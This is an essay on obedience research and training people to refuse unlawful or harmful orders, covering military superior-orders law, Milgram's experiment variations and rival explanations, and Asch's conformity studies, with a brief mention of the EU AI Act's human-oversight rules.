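# Can people be trained to refuse unlawful or harmful orders? The evidence from obedience research

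## What refusing an order takes, and what training could change

Obedience research is the part of social psychology that studies when people follow instructions from someone in authority, and when they stop. It developed after the Second World War, against the background of trials in which German officers and officials pleaded that they had followed orders. Its best-known result comes from Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s. In one version, 65% of participants followed an experimenter's instructions to keep giving what they believed were electric shocks, up to the top of the scale. A practical question is whether education or training can make people more likely to refuse unlawful or harmful orders while still following proper ones.

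Several institutions already operate as if people can be trained to refuse unlawful or harmful orders, though their safeguards do little if those people go along anyway. Armies tell soldiers to refuse criminal orders, and hospitals count on nurses and junior doctors to question a senior doctor's mistake. The European Union's AI Act extends the idea to machines by requiring makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them in use and disregard, override or reverse their output (European Commission, *Article 14*). The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that the Act also obliges providers to make overseers aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what it failed to flag. These duties take effect on 2 December 2027 for one class of high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for another, according to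 artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

### Terms

Everyday speech runs together several kinds of behaviour that researchers measure separately.

- *Obedience* is doing what a person in authority tells one to do. A private digs a trench because the sergeant ordered it.
- *Conformity* is going along with what a group says or does, without an order. A juror votes to convict because the other eleven have.
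- *Refusal* is openly not carrying out an order. A guard tells the officer, "I won't hit him."
- *Speaking up* is telling a superior directly that an action is wrong or unsafe. A co-pilot tells the captain that the aircraft is too low.
- *Selective refusal* is refusing harmful or unlawful orders while still following proper ones. A soldier declines to shoot a prisoner and then stands guard over him as ordered.

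Refusal in this sense excludes quiet evasion, such as a soldier deliberately aiming high or a clerk deliberately losing a file. Evasion can save lives, but the superior may never learn that anyone objected, and an observer may record it as obedience or incompetence. Speaking up can also fall short of refusal, because a co-pilot who warns the captain may still carry out the next instruction.

### The duty to refuse

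The duty to refuse orders is most developed in military law. A soldier must obey lawful orders, must refuse manifestly unlawful ones, and generally cannot use a superior's order as a full defence to a crime. An order is *manifestly unlawful* when its illegality would be obvious to any ordinary person who received it.

The modern rule on responsibility for following orders comes from Nuremberg. The Allies' 1945 charter for the tribunal stated that an order from a government or a superior "shall not free him from responsibility", though the judges could consider it when setting the punishment. In 1950 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body, restated the rule and added the condition "provided a moral choice was in fact possible to him". In *Affirmation of the Principles of International Law*, the international judge Cassese describes the Nuremberg principles as now widely accepted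 customary law.

Garraway (1999), in *Superior orders and the International Criminal Court*, finds the idea of a plainly illegal order in a 1921 German judgment on a submarine crew that fired on the lifeboats of a hospital ship. The court held that subordinates could normally assume an order was legal, but not when everybody, including the accused, knew beyond doubt that it was against the law. The 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court similarly limits the defence of superior orders for war crimes. It allows the defence only if the accused was legally obliged to obey and did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. An order to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always counts as manifestly unlawful.

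Cassese regards that article as a departure from the Nuremberg rule. Garraway, a British army lawyer who helped negotiate the statute, thinks the article is faithful to what the charter's drafters intended, because they were writing for the trial of major war criminals, not private soldiers. He gives ammunition as an example of a hard case. Bullets that expand in the body are illegal, but few privates could recognise one, so a soldier may load what the army issued without knowing that anything is wrong.

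The Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025) collects the American rules, which require refusal in some cases and discourage it in others. Willfully disobeying a superior officer's lawful command is a crime, punishable by death in wartime. The Defense Department's Law of War Manual requires troops to refuse "clearly illegal orders to commit law of war violations", such as an order to fire on the shipwrecked. Under the same manual, they need not screen orders for questionable points of legality and may presume an order lawful unless they know otherwise. If they obey and face trial for the act, the order is a defense unless they knew it was unlawful or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. In 1973 a military appeals court applied that test and upheld Lieutenant William Calley's conviction for murdering villagers at My Lai in Vietnam.

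Legal commentators disagree about how much guidance the rule on manifestly unlawful orders gives a soldier in the moment. Shulkitas (2026), in *The Discipline of Refusal*, calls the rule clear. Maurer (2026), in *Congress Must Define 'Unlawful Order' Under Military Law*, agrees only about atrocities. He writes that US military law has no exact definition of an unlawful order and that most troubling orders are "in shades of gray". He also notes that the military code sets no penalty for failing to disobey an unlawful order, so a soldier who carries one out is liable only if the act itself was a crime. Soldiers therefore have an incentive to obey, because they can be tried for refusing and win only if a judge agrees that the order was unlawful.

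Some orders are harmful but lawful, and military guidance on them conflicts. Army doctrine, as Maurer quotes it, tells soldiers to disobey an "unlawful or immoral order", yet American military courts have held that conscience, religion or personal philosophy cannot excuse disobedience. *The Military Officer’s Oath to Disobey Lawful but Unethical Orders* (Braver, 2026) describes a contradiction in officers' professional code, which requires them both to obey lawful orders and to disobey unethical ones. The difficulty is smaller in a hospital or a cockpit, where the usual standard is harm. A nurse who questions a tenfold overdose does not need to know whether giving it would break a law.

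### Four steps to a refusal

To refuse an order, a person has to notice that something is wrong, judge the order unlawful or harmful, decide to resist, and then act effectively. Knowing the rule is only part of this. People can fail at any step, and the remedy depends on which step failed.

People fail to notice that an order is unlawful or harmful when they can't see the relevant fact, as with Garraway's bullets, or when each person handles only part of the task. Shulkitas compares an officer in that position to a welder working on a hull who can't tell from the work what the ship is for. Automation bias also often keeps people from noticing a problem, since an overseer who doesn't check the output won't learn that there was anything to override.

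Judging an order depends on law and ethics but also on who gives it. Maurer suspects that subordinates are less likely to question an order when the superior's rank is much higher, when the task is routine, and when they trust the superior to have taken legal advice. He bases this on his experience of receiving orders and working as a military lawyer. He says no one has studied what leads troops without legal training to conclude that an order is lawful or unlawful. This gap matters because lessons on the law of war are meant to train that judgement.

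A person may correctly judge that an order is unlawful or harmful and still obey it. In 2025 a court order barred the staff of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, from Social Security records. Many employees of the Social Security Administration kept giving them access because they feared dismissal, according to Brookings' *When told to break the law must feds just follow orders*. Fear of losing a job is one obstacle to refusing. Another is displaced responsibility, which means treating the person who gave the order as responsible for the result.

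Acting effectively depends partly on knowing what to say, whom to tell, and what authority one has to stop the work. According to Brookings, the Social Security employees had another option but probably did not know it. An FBI supervisor in the same account quit in January 2026 after being told to stop an investigation. Resignation can be an honourable protest, but it leaves the instruction in place for the next person in the post.

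Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of the people who reach each of the four steps succeed at it. The share who end up refusing effectively is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. A course that improved one or more steps without worsening the others would raise that share.

| Invented case | Share who refuse effectively |
|---|---|
| 80% succeed at every step | 41% |
| A course raises judging to 95% | 49% |
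| A course raises judging to 100% | 51% |
| A course raises every step to 90% | 66% |
| Only 20% succeed at acting, 80% elsewhere | 10% |
| The same, after a course raises judging to 100% | 13% |

A perfect course on the law of war would therefore leave about half of these people complying. If few of them know how to act on an objection, the course would achieve almost nothing, and practising what to say and whom to call would do far more. This calculation assumes that training one step does not affect the others, but in practice it may. For example, someone who has rehearsed the words of a refusal might find it easier to decide to refuse.

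Small gains are also hard to detect. A trial would need about 650 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 41% and 49% at the usual standard of statistical significance. A smaller trial that finds no effect may have missed a real one.

### How good the evidence is

Researchers can't order soldiers to commit a real war crime to see who refuses, so studies of training rely on substitutes. These are listed below from weakest to strongest, by how close they come to a real refusal.

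1. *What people say they would do.* Surveys and written scenarios are cheap and can reach thousands. They test judging fairly well, but nobody answering one has a superior in the room or a career at stake. When UMass Amherst (2025) reported that 80% of 818 US troops understood their duty to disobey certain orders, it measured knowledge and stated views.
2. *What people do in a simulation.* An actor plays the overbearing surgeon, or an experimenter gives the order, and observers record the response. All four steps come into play, though participants may guess the purpose or behave well because someone is watching.
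3. *What people do months afterwards.* A delayed test, ideally in a different setting and without warning, shows whether the lesson lasted. Researchers call this transfer: something learned in training shows up later, in a different situation.
4. *Records from real work.* Incident reports, complaints, recordings and injury figures concern real orders with real consequences.

The ranking measures how realistic the evidence is, not whether the training caused the change. If a police force introduces a course, body cameras and a new chief in the same year and complaints then fall, no one can tell from the records alone whether the course was responsible. A simulation that randomly assigns people to training can show whether the training caused a change, but not whether the effect would hold under real working conditions. Records also depend on what people write down, so a course that encourages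 speaking up may increase the number of reported incidents while making the work safer.

### Counting the proper orders that people refuse

A trial that presents only bad orders cannot tell better judgement from general defiance. Someone who refuses everything would get a perfect score.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a unit receives 1,000 orders in a year and 10 are unlawful. Before training, its members refuse 4 of the unlawful orders and, by mistake, 10 of the 990 lawful ones. After training, they refuse 8 of the unlawful orders and 50 of the lawful ones. A study of unlawful orders alone would show that the course had doubled refusals. The commander would see refusals rise from 14 to 58, with 50 of the 58 wrong, and would probably cancel the course. Because unlawful orders are rare in a functioning army, even a slight rise in suspicion of all orders produces far more wrong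 refusals than right ones.

Soldiers who balk at a lawful order under fire can get others killed, and an officer corps that chooses which lawful policies to carry out has taken power from the elected government. Shulkitas calls a force that is quick to refuse "a catastrophe waiting for an opportunity", but worries equally about one that carries out every order. The sensible goal for training is to have soldiers refuse unlawful orders and obey lawful ones, and a fair test of that training needs to include both.

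Modest evidence suggests that people can be committed to an institution and still refuse to take part in its crimes. Maurer cites a survey of more than 700 American paratroopers in the late 1970s. Those most committed to the military were the most likely to endorse obeying legal orders, even immoral ones, but they did not endorse obeying definitely illegal orders, such as orders to take part in war crimes. Surveys are the weakest evidence in the ranking. This one also shows that people who reject illegal orders may still endorse obeying harmful orders that are legal.

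A good trial would also record responses between obeying and refusing. Army doctrine tells a soldier with doubts to ask the superior for clarification and to seek legal advice if there is time. In ABC News' *Can military members refuse orders?*, the military-law scholar Rachel VanLandingham similarly advises service members to consult a military lawyer and, if the order still seems unlawful, to disobey it and "see what happens". For orders that are lawful but seem to threaten the constitution, Shulkitas wants officers to put the concern in writing to the commander, copy an inspector general, and let the commander decide whether to carry out the order. Scoring every question as a refusal would overstate defiance, while scoring it as obedience would miss the pause in which a superior might withdraw a bad order.

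## Milgram's shock experiments: when people obey and when they stop

Stanley Milgram ran 23 versions of his obedience experiment between August 1961 and May 1962, most with 40 participants and the rest with 20. The headline figure of 65% comes from one version, in which 26 of 40 men went to the top of the shock scale. In other versions the share ranged from none to more than 90%. Milgram recruited from the same part of Connecticut throughout, so differences in the situation probably explain most of that range. The variations are more useful than the 65% figure for training people to refuse, because they show which changes made refusal more common.

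### What happened in the laboratory

Milgram (1963), in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, describes recruiting men aged 20 to 50 for what he told them was a study of memory and learning. They included postal clerks, teachers, engineers and labourers. Each earned $4.50 for turning up and could keep it whatever happened next. At the laboratory each man met a stern experimenter in a grey coat, played by a biology teacher, and a likeable accountant who posed as a second volunteer. A session then went like this:

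1. The two volunteers drew slips of paper to decide who would be the teacher and who the learner. Both slips read "Teacher", so the real participant always got that role.
2. The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room and attached an electrode to his wrist. He said that the shocks could be extremely painful but would do no permanent damage.
3. The teacher sat down at a panel of 30 switches, which rose in steps of 15 volts from 15 to 450. The labels ran from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches bore only the letters XXX. He felt a real sample shock of 45 volts. The learner never received any.
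4. The teacher tested the learner's memory for pairs of words. After each wrong answer he had to announce the voltage and give a shock one step higher than the last. The learner got about three answers wrong for every one he got right.
5. When the teacher balked, the experimenter used up to four prods. He began with "Please continue". If that failed, he told the teacher that the experiment required it, and next that it was "absolutely essential". The last prod was "You have no other choice, you must go on." If the teacher still refused, the session ended.

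The learner's protests followed a script, which differed between versions. In the 1963 version he made no sound until 300 volts, when he pounded on the wall. He pounded again at 315 volts and then fell silent. In most other versions he protested aloud. *The Perils of Obedience* describes him grunting at 75 volts, complaining loudly at 120, demanding to be let out at 150 and screaming in agony at 285. In some versions he mentioned heart trouble before the experiment began and complained about his heart as the shocks increased.

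Milgram counted a man as obedient only if he pressed the last switch. In the 1963 version, 26 of the 40 participants did so, far more than people had predicted, although the experimenter had no power to punish anyone who left. With so small a sample, the true rate for men like these could plausibly be from about 50% to 78%. Few of the men were calm. Milgram reports that participants sweated, trembled and dug their nails into their flesh, and that 14 of the 40 laughed nervously. One businessman pushed his fist into his forehead and muttered "Oh God, let's stop it", but obeyed to the end.

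Many of Milgram's participants had clearly taken the first two steps towards refusing, noticing that something was wrong and judging the order harmful. Some, Milgram writes, were "totally convinced of the wrongness of their actions" but could not openly break with the experimenter. Others quietly evaded the order by giving the briefest shock they could, and said afterwards that this showed their humanity. If the shocks had been real, the learner would still have received all 30. A course on right and wrong would have taught these participants something they already believed.

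### What changed the result

In *Meta-Milgram*, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) checked the results of each version against Milgram's handwritten data sheets in the Yale archive. The table uses their counts, except in the last row, which follows Milgram's own account.

| Version | Went to 450 volts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Another person presses the switch; the participant only reads out the words | 37 of 40 | 92.5% |
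| Learner in the next room, pounding on the wall | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| Learner in the next room, with heart trouble | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| Learner in the next room, protesting aloud | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
| Heart-trouble version moved from Yale to a dingy office in Bridgeport | 19 of 40 | 47.5% |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| Participant holds the learner's hand on a shock plate | 12 of 40 | 30% |
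| Experimenter leaves and gives orders by telephone | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
| Experimenter leaves and an ordinary man suggests the shock levels | 4 of 20 | 20% |
| Learner is a friend or relative of the participant | 3 of 20 | 15% |
| Participant chooses the shock level | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |
| Two experimenters disagree about whether to continue | 0 of 20 | 0% |

The zero comes from Milgram's report that when two experimenters of equal rank gave opposite instructions, nobody gave a shock past the point where the experimenters disagreed. That part of the session ended at 150 volts. Nick Haslam and colleagues instead counted a second part, because it gave everyone a chance to go on. In that part, 4 of the 20 went on to the highest shock, so by either count most people stopped when one authority dissented.

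When participants could choose the shock level, the average was below 60 volts, lower than the level at which the learner first grunted. This is strong evidence against the idea that the orders merely gave cruel people an excuse. Bringing the learner closer cut obedience by half, and taking the experimenter out of the room cut it by almost two-thirds. If a participant had refused, the experimenter could often get him to continue by coming back into the room. Participants also refused far more often when they saw others refuse.

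The evidence that Yale's prestige made people obey is weaker than textbooks suggest. The share of participants who obeyed fell from 65% at Yale to 47.5% in the Bridgeport office, but Milgram also ran the heart-trouble version at Yale with different actors as experimenter and learner, and obedience there was 50%. Changing the actors therefore made nearly as much difference as leaving the university, and with 40 people in each group, either difference could be due to chance.

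People may follow someone of no special standing if a person who does have standing has appointed him. Authority works this way in most organisations, where a new supervisor's instructions count from the first day. In one version of the experiment, the experimenter put a supposed fellow volunteer in charge of the shock levels before leaving, and 11 of 20 participants went to the end. Textbooks usually cite a similar version to show that people do not obey an ordinary man, but in that version the fellow volunteer only suggested raising the shocks and had no authority to decide.

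Nick Haslam and colleagues also pooled 21 versions, leaving out two in which obeying the experimenter meant stopping. Of 740 people, 323 went to 450 volts, or 43.6%. The researchers coded each version for 14 features and used logistic regression, a method that estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. Eight features made a reliable difference. People obeyed less in these cases:

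- the experimenter left the shock level to them
- two experimenters contradicted each other
- fellow participants rebelled
- the experimenter was out of the room
- the learner was close by
- the learner was someone they knew

Participants obeyed more when another person gave the shock. They also seemed to obey more when a fellow volunteer was in charge, but the researchers suspect this odd result is a statistical artefact. Direct instructions to increase the shocks had the strongest influence. When someone gave such instructions, 49% of participants went up to the maximum shock, compared with 12% when nobody did. The setting and the participant's sex had no reliable effect. Milgram tried several features in only one version of the experiment each, so no analysis can fully separate the effect of such a feature from that of anything else peculiar to its version.

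One of the two versions they left out tested a proper order. The learner asked for the shocks to continue, the experimenter told the participant to stop, and all 20 participants stopped. Obedience protected the learner in this version, so it would be a mistake to train people to defy all orders. Milgram scored only one kind of response in each version, so his data cannot show whether the people who refused harmful orders were also quicker to resist proper ones.

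### Why so many refusals come at 150 volts

In the versions of Milgram's experiment where the learner could be heard, people who refused most often stopped at 150 volts. Miller's *Reflections on "Replicating Milgram" (Burger, 2009)* quotes figures from Dominic Packer's 2008 analysis of eight versions: 36.88% of those who refused stopped at 150 volts, and 10.63% stopped at 315 volts, the next most common point. Versions with less obedience overall had more refusals at 150 volts but not at other points. The learner's increasing expressions of pain had no comparable effect.

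The learner is a willing volunteer until 150 volts, when he first demands to be released. After that, the participant and the experimenter are holding him against his will. Packer concluded that those who refused to continue believed his right to leave overrode the experimenter's orders. The 1963 version supports this, because most refusals there followed the learner's protest rather than a particular voltage. He said nothing at 150 volts, and nobody stopped at that level. Of the 14 men who refused, 9 gave their last shock at 300 or 315 volts, the two levels at which he pounded on the wall.

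Another version of the experiment is consistent with Packer's reading. When the learner said at the outset that he would take part only if he could leave when he wanted, 16 of 40 participants continued to the final shock, compared with 25 of 40 when he set no such condition. The pooled regression did not confirm that this effect was reliable.

People who continued past the learner's demand to be released seldom stopped later. In the heart-trouble version, 33 of 40 continued beyond 150 volts, and 26 of those 33 (79%) went on to give the maximum shock. Each switch added only 15 volts, so a man who had just given 180 had little reason to see 195 as different. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door effect, in which agreeing to something small makes people more likely to agree to something larger.

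### Later experiments

Ethics rules now prevent researchers from repeating the full procedure, so Jerry Burger (2009) repeated the heart-trouble version and stopped it just after the 150-volt demand. He screened out people who might react badly, told participants several times that they could leave and keep the money, and had a clinical psychologist run the sessions (Uzelac and Yang, *Obedience to Authority*). In the base condition, 70% were ready to go on past 150 volts, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's version. The difference was not statistically significant.

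If 79% of Burger's participants who were willing to go past 150 volts had continued to the end, as Milgram's did, full obedience would have been about 55%. This projection assumes that people in 2009 would have behaved like people in 1962 after the point where Burger stopped. Miller finds the 150-volt cut-off convincing but points out that the screening removed well over half of the volunteers. Nobody knows how the excluded people would have behaved.

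In Poland, Doliński and colleagues (2017) used a similar shortened procedure and found that 90% complied fully. Participants were three times as likely to withdraw when the learner was a woman, but with so few withdrawals the difference could easily be chance. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, again found 90% in their standard condition, where 36 of 40 people pressed all ten switches up to 150 volts. In the 2025 experiment, the learner cried out but never asked to be released, and the session ended at the tenth switch. Because participants never faced the learner's demand for release, which prompts so many refusals, the high rate doesn't show that Poles are more obedient than Americans.

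Grzyb and Dolinski also tested whether people would be less willing to hurt someone they had just taught. Half of their participants spent about eight minutes teaching the learner before testing him. Nine of these 40 refused, compared with four of the 40 who only tested him, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experimenter had to prod participants more often if they had taught the learner, and that difference was significant. A few minutes of cooperation may therefore make people more reluctant, but this experiment is too small to show that it makes them more likely to refuse.

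Another Polish study, summarised in *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* (Psychology & Psychiatry Journal, 2024), confirmed that people obeyed more with the experimenter close by and less with the learner close by. Laura Niemi, Edouard Machery and John Doris count 20 replications around the world, some of them loose, in *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism* (Scientific American, 2024). In one replication, participants followed orders to upset job applicants until the applicants failed a test. In another, game-show contestants shocked one another before a studio audience. The basic result clearly holds outside the Yale laboratory. The replications are much less informative about the variations, because few of them have enough refusals to compare.

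### Why people kept going

Milgram explained obedience by what he called the *agentic state*. His central claim was that a person under authority comes to see himself as "the instrument for carrying out another person's wishes" and stops feeling responsible for what he does. In this state, he still has a conscience but applies it to how well he does the job.

Two participants in Milgram's account illustrate his point about responsibility. Fred Prozi (Milgram changed the names) protested after 180 volts that he was not going to kill the man in the next room, and asked who would take responsibility. The experimenter said that he would, and Prozi accepted this and carried on. He later asked again, got the same answer and continued to the end of the shock scale. Gretchen Brandt, a medical technician, stopped at 210 volts and said that she did not want to be responsible if anything happened to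 the learner.

The theory of the agentic state fits the version in which another person pressed the switch. Participants excused themselves by saying that whoever pressed it was responsible, and 37 of 40 continued. The theory is less able to explain the effect of the learner's position. Obedience fell from 62.5% to 30% as the learner moved from the next room to within the participant's reach, although the experimenter offered to take just as much responsibility. Saying that the learner's closeness makes the agentic state harder to enter describes this result without explaining it.

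Milgram also asked people afterwards to divide the responsibility between themselves, the experimenter and the learner. Grzyb and Dolinski report that those who had refused put most of it on themselves, while those who had fully obeyed put only slightly more on the experimenter than on themselves. The theory of the agentic state would lead us to expect obedient people to put more of it on the experimenter. Grzyb and Dolinski, who defend the theory, reply that people may blame themselves more in hindsight than they did during the experiment.

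The main rival theory, *engaged followership*, comes from Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam (not the Nick Haslam of *Meta-Milgram*). It holds that people harm others because they believe in a cause and trust the person who represents it. *Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity* (Haslam and Reicher, 2012) extends the idea to tyranny more widely and argues that tyranny depends on followers who identify with authorities and accept their account of vicious acts as virtuous. In Milgram's laboratory the cause was science, and on this theory participants continued if they sided with the experimenter and stopped if they came to side with the learner.

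Their best evidence is how participants responded to the experimenter's four prods. Only the last is plainly an order, and Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015) report in *Shock Treatment* that participants nearly always refused it. "Yes I do have a choice," one man told the experimenter. Participants who heard the last prod had already resisted the other three, so its wording may not have mattered. But when a later study gave different prods to different people, the order again worked worst. Grzyb and Dolinski object that a polite request from a professor can feel like an order. They also argue that the last prod broke a promise that participants could withdraw at any time. That may explain refusals in modern replications, which make the promise repeatedly. It is less convincing for Milgram's own sessions, because his 1963 report mentions only a promise that people could keep the money.

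Engaged followership also explains why people spared friends and relatives, whose side they were already on. Elsewhere the evidence is mixed:

- Reicher and colleagues asked outsiders to read descriptions of 15 of Milgram's versions and estimate whom a participant would identify with. Versions that seemed to favour the experimenter did have more obedience. In the heart-trouble version, however, experts thought people would identify more with the learner, and most participants obeyed anyway.
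- In 2015 Alexander Haslam and colleagues restaged five of the versions with 14 professional actors, each playing a character who did not know what was coming. Characters who identified more with the experimenter gave stronger shocks. Fourteen actors are thin evidence about how anyone else would behave.
- Birney and colleagues (2022), in *Engaged followership and toxic science*, ran online experiments on whether people follow harmful instructions further when the research seems more typical of science. They did so in two studies, but a third did not replicate the effect.
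- Grzyb, Dolinski and others told some participants in 2025 that they were helping with a purely commercial marketing test. These people obeyed as much as those who thought they were serving science.

The last finding is hard for the theory to explain, as is the result from the Bridgeport office, where weaker ties to a great university did not reliably reduce obedience. Grzyb and Dolinski add that willing followers would not have suffered as Milgram's participants did. This objection seems weaker, since a person can believe in a cause and still hate what it requires. *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* (Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues, 2018) reports that people tried to help the learner by emphasizing the correct answers while they continued to shock him. Uzelac and Yang add that those who identified with science helped and hesitated more, though they reported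 less stress.

Social awkwardness may explain much of what remains. Milgram noticed that people feared seeming arrogant and rude if they walked out. Raphaël Künstler (2024), whose figures Grzyb and Dolinski report, sorted Milgram's versions by whether participants had to confront the experimenter in order to stop. Obedience averaged about 55% in the versions that required a confrontation and 11% in those that didn't. This fits the telephone version and the free choice of shocks well. But Künstler sorted the versions when the results were already known. Awkwardness also doesn't explain why 70% of participants refused when they had to force a man's hand onto a plate, since they faced the same experimenter.

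No single theory explains every result in the table, and the same person could have several of these motives. Each theory suggests a different lesson for training. If people obey because they hand over responsibility, a course should make them feel that they are still responsible for what they do. If they obey because they believe in the cause, a course should teach them to ask what the cause is being used to justify. If they obey because a confrontation is embarrassing, they need to practise confronting someone in authority.

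### Did participants believe the shocks were real?

Most of this theorising is irrelevant if participants saw through the deception. Gina Perry and colleagues (2020), in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, revived an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata. In 18 of the 23 versions, people who fully believed they were causing pain gave lower shocks on average than people who had doubts. Perry made a stronger claim to PsyPost, quoted in The Stream, that believers were two and a half times as likely to defy the experimenter. PsyPost also mentions recordings in which most obedient participants justified themselves by saying the learner was not really being harmed.

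Niemi, Machery and Doris disagree. They reanalysed Milgram's data and found that the great majority of participants said they had believed the shocks were real, and that obedient and disobedient participants reported similar levels of belief. They also ask why anyone would sweat and tremble over shocks they knew were fake.

The disagreement comes partly from where one draws the line between believing and doubting, but the answers are also hard to interpret. Milgram asked the question after telling participants that the shocks were fake, when anyone who had gone to 450 volts had a good reason to remember having doubts. A participant who said that the learner "was not really harmed" may also have fully believed that he was causing pain, but trusted the experimenter's promise that the shocks would do no lasting damage.

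If Perry's ratio is right and, for illustration, half of the participants in the 65% version fully believed in the shocks, then about 50% of the believers and 80% of the doubters would have obeyed. The 65% figure would overstate obedience among people who thought the shocks were real, but half of them would still have continued to the end. Disbelief also explains little about the variations. Obedience fell by 40 percentage points when the orders came by telephone, although a man who thought the shocks were fake had no more to fear from continuing than when the experimenter was in the room.

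In *Manufacturing Pessimism*, Lönnqvist (2026) draws on archival research to argue that Milgram adjusted the procedure until it produced high obedience, edited his film to play down resistance, and let interviewers press people until they described themselves as obedient. Lönnqvist still accepts that the experiments demonstrate the influence of the situation, which seems right. The 65% is a poor estimate of how often people in general obey harmful orders, because Milgram built the situation to be hard to leave. The differences between versions are less affected by this criticism, but the experimenter often went beyond the four prods and may not have pushed equally hard in every version.

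### How people resisted

Counting who reached 450 volts hides what people said along the way. The sociologist Matthew Hollander (2015), in *The repertoire of resistance*, analysed recordings of 117 sessions from five of Milgram's versions. He found six ways in which people resisted, from the subtle to the explicit:

- falling silent or hesitating
- groaning, sighing or swearing
- laughing
- speaking to the learner
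- questioning the experimenter, for example by asking him to check on the learner
- trying outright to stop, with words such as "I can't do this anymore"

Obedient and defiant participants used all six forms of resistance, so even the obedient ones did not simply do as they were told. The groups differed in how often and how firmly they resisted. Among defiant participants, 98% made at least one outright attempt to stop, compared with fewer than 20% of obedient ones. Some of that gap follows from the scoring, since participants counted as defiant if they ended the session, and they could hardly do that without trying to stop. The more telling finding is that so many obedient participants never said they wanted to stop, despite their distress.

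Participants who tried outright to stop often failed. Prozi said "I refuse to take the responsibility", but soon turned his objection into a question about who would take it, and the experimenter had an answer ready. Brandt made a statement, gave her reason and repeated both each time the experimenter pushed back. She stayed polite throughout and told the interviewer afterwards that she had not felt tense.

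Hollander suggested that people could learn such practices and use them against unethical orders at work, for instance when a co-pilot has to challenge a captain. He studied recordings and did not train anyone, so this remains a hypothesis. People may speak firmly because they have already decided to stop, in which case teaching the words alone would change little. To test this, researchers would have to teach the practices to a randomly chosen half of a group and then give everyone both harmful and proper orders.

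## Group pressure: Asch's experiments and the effect of one dissenter

Most of Milgram's participants faced the experimenter alone. Soldiers, nurses and officials usually receive orders alongside colleagues, and if everyone else goes along, a person with doubts has to oppose the group as well as the superior. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch measured how strongly a group can influence someone even when nobody gives an order, and found that a single dissenter greatly weakens that influence. If the same is true of orders, training a few people to refuse could change what many others do.

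### Judging lines against a unanimous group

In *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, Asch (1956) told male students that they were taking part in a test of visual judgement. They sat in a classroom in groups of about eight, looked at a line on one card, and said aloud which of three lines on another card had the same length. Only one student in each group was a real participant. The others were working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer. The line they chose was 0.75 to 1.75 inches too long or too short. The participant answered next to last. The others spoke firmly but did not argue with him or look at him.

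The task was easy without a group. Of 37 students who wrote down their answers independently, 35 made no mistakes. The 123 participants who faced a unanimous group gave wrong answers 36.8% of the time over 12 trials. Individuals differed widely. Of the 123, 29 never gave in, 48 gave in on one to five trials, 40 on six to eleven, and 6 on all twelve, so 63% gave in on fewer than half of the trials.

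Most people in Asch's experiments resisted the group most of the time, although group pressure still led to errors in more than a third of answers to questions that almost everyone got right alone. Popular accounts often leave the impression that most people usually gave in. The Psychologist describes Richard Griggs's check of 20 textbooks, which found that 16 gave the share of participants who followed the group at least once, about 75%, but none gave the share who defied it at least once, 95%. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only the first will misjudge the experiment.

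Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, describes what participants told him afterwards. Some of those who gave in had decided they were wrong and the group was right. Others suspected the group was mistaken, perhaps because of an optical illusion, but went along anyway. A few thought their different answers revealed a defect in themselves that they had to hide. Of the four steps to a refusal, some people failed at judging and others at deciding to resist.

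Many of those who stayed independent trusted their eyes. Others came to believe the group was probably right, but felt obliged to report what they saw. This is encouraging for training because it suggests that a sense of duty can keep people independent even when they lose confidence. A junior doctor who is unsure about a dose could still feel obliged to say it looks wrong.

### How one ally changes the result

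Asch then varied the size of the group and whether it was unanimous.

| What the participant faced | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| No group | Under 1% |
| One person giving wrong answers | Very few |
| Two people giving wrong answers | 13.6% |
| Three people giving wrong answers | 31.8% |
| A large unanimous group | 36.8% |
| A large group and one ally who answered correctly | About a quarter of the unanimous rate |
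| A large group and one dissenter who was even more wrong | 9% |
| A large group and one dissenter who was less wrong | About two-thirds of the unanimous rate |

Groups of more than three people added little more pressure than groups of three, but one ally removed most of the pressure. The ally helped even when wrong, and someone who chose a worse line than the group's helped participants more than someone who chose a line closer to the correct one. Even a poorly reasoned objection in a meeting may therefore make it easier for someone else to raise a good one.

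In one version of the experiment, a partner gave correct answers for six trials and then joined the group. During those six trials, 18 of the 27 participants never gave in to the group. After the partner switched, participants gave in about as often as people who had never had a partner. Asch was surprised that resisting the group with a partner had not made people more independent. Errors rose less when the partner instead left the room, supposedly for an appointment with the dean, than when he joined the group.

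Asch's result suggests that people who practise resisting among supportive classmates in a course may not resist later, when everyone around them complies. His participants had only a few minutes of practice, so longer training might do better. The result also suggests that a colleague who objects and then backs down may do little lasting good.

Asch's participants had to answer in public. Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, describe considerable support for the view that people in such experiments adopt the group's answer publicly while keeping their own opinion. If so, letting people answer privately should reduce conformity, which is an argument for confidential ways to report a bad order. But privacy does not remove group influence. In a 1955 experiment by Richard Crutchfield, people said anonymously whether a society could suspend free speech when it felt threatened.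 Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, report that 58% agreed under group pressure, compared with 19% without it. Some of Crutchfield's participants may have changed their minds, since other people's views are better evidence about politics than about the length of a line they can see.

### Replications, payment and schooling

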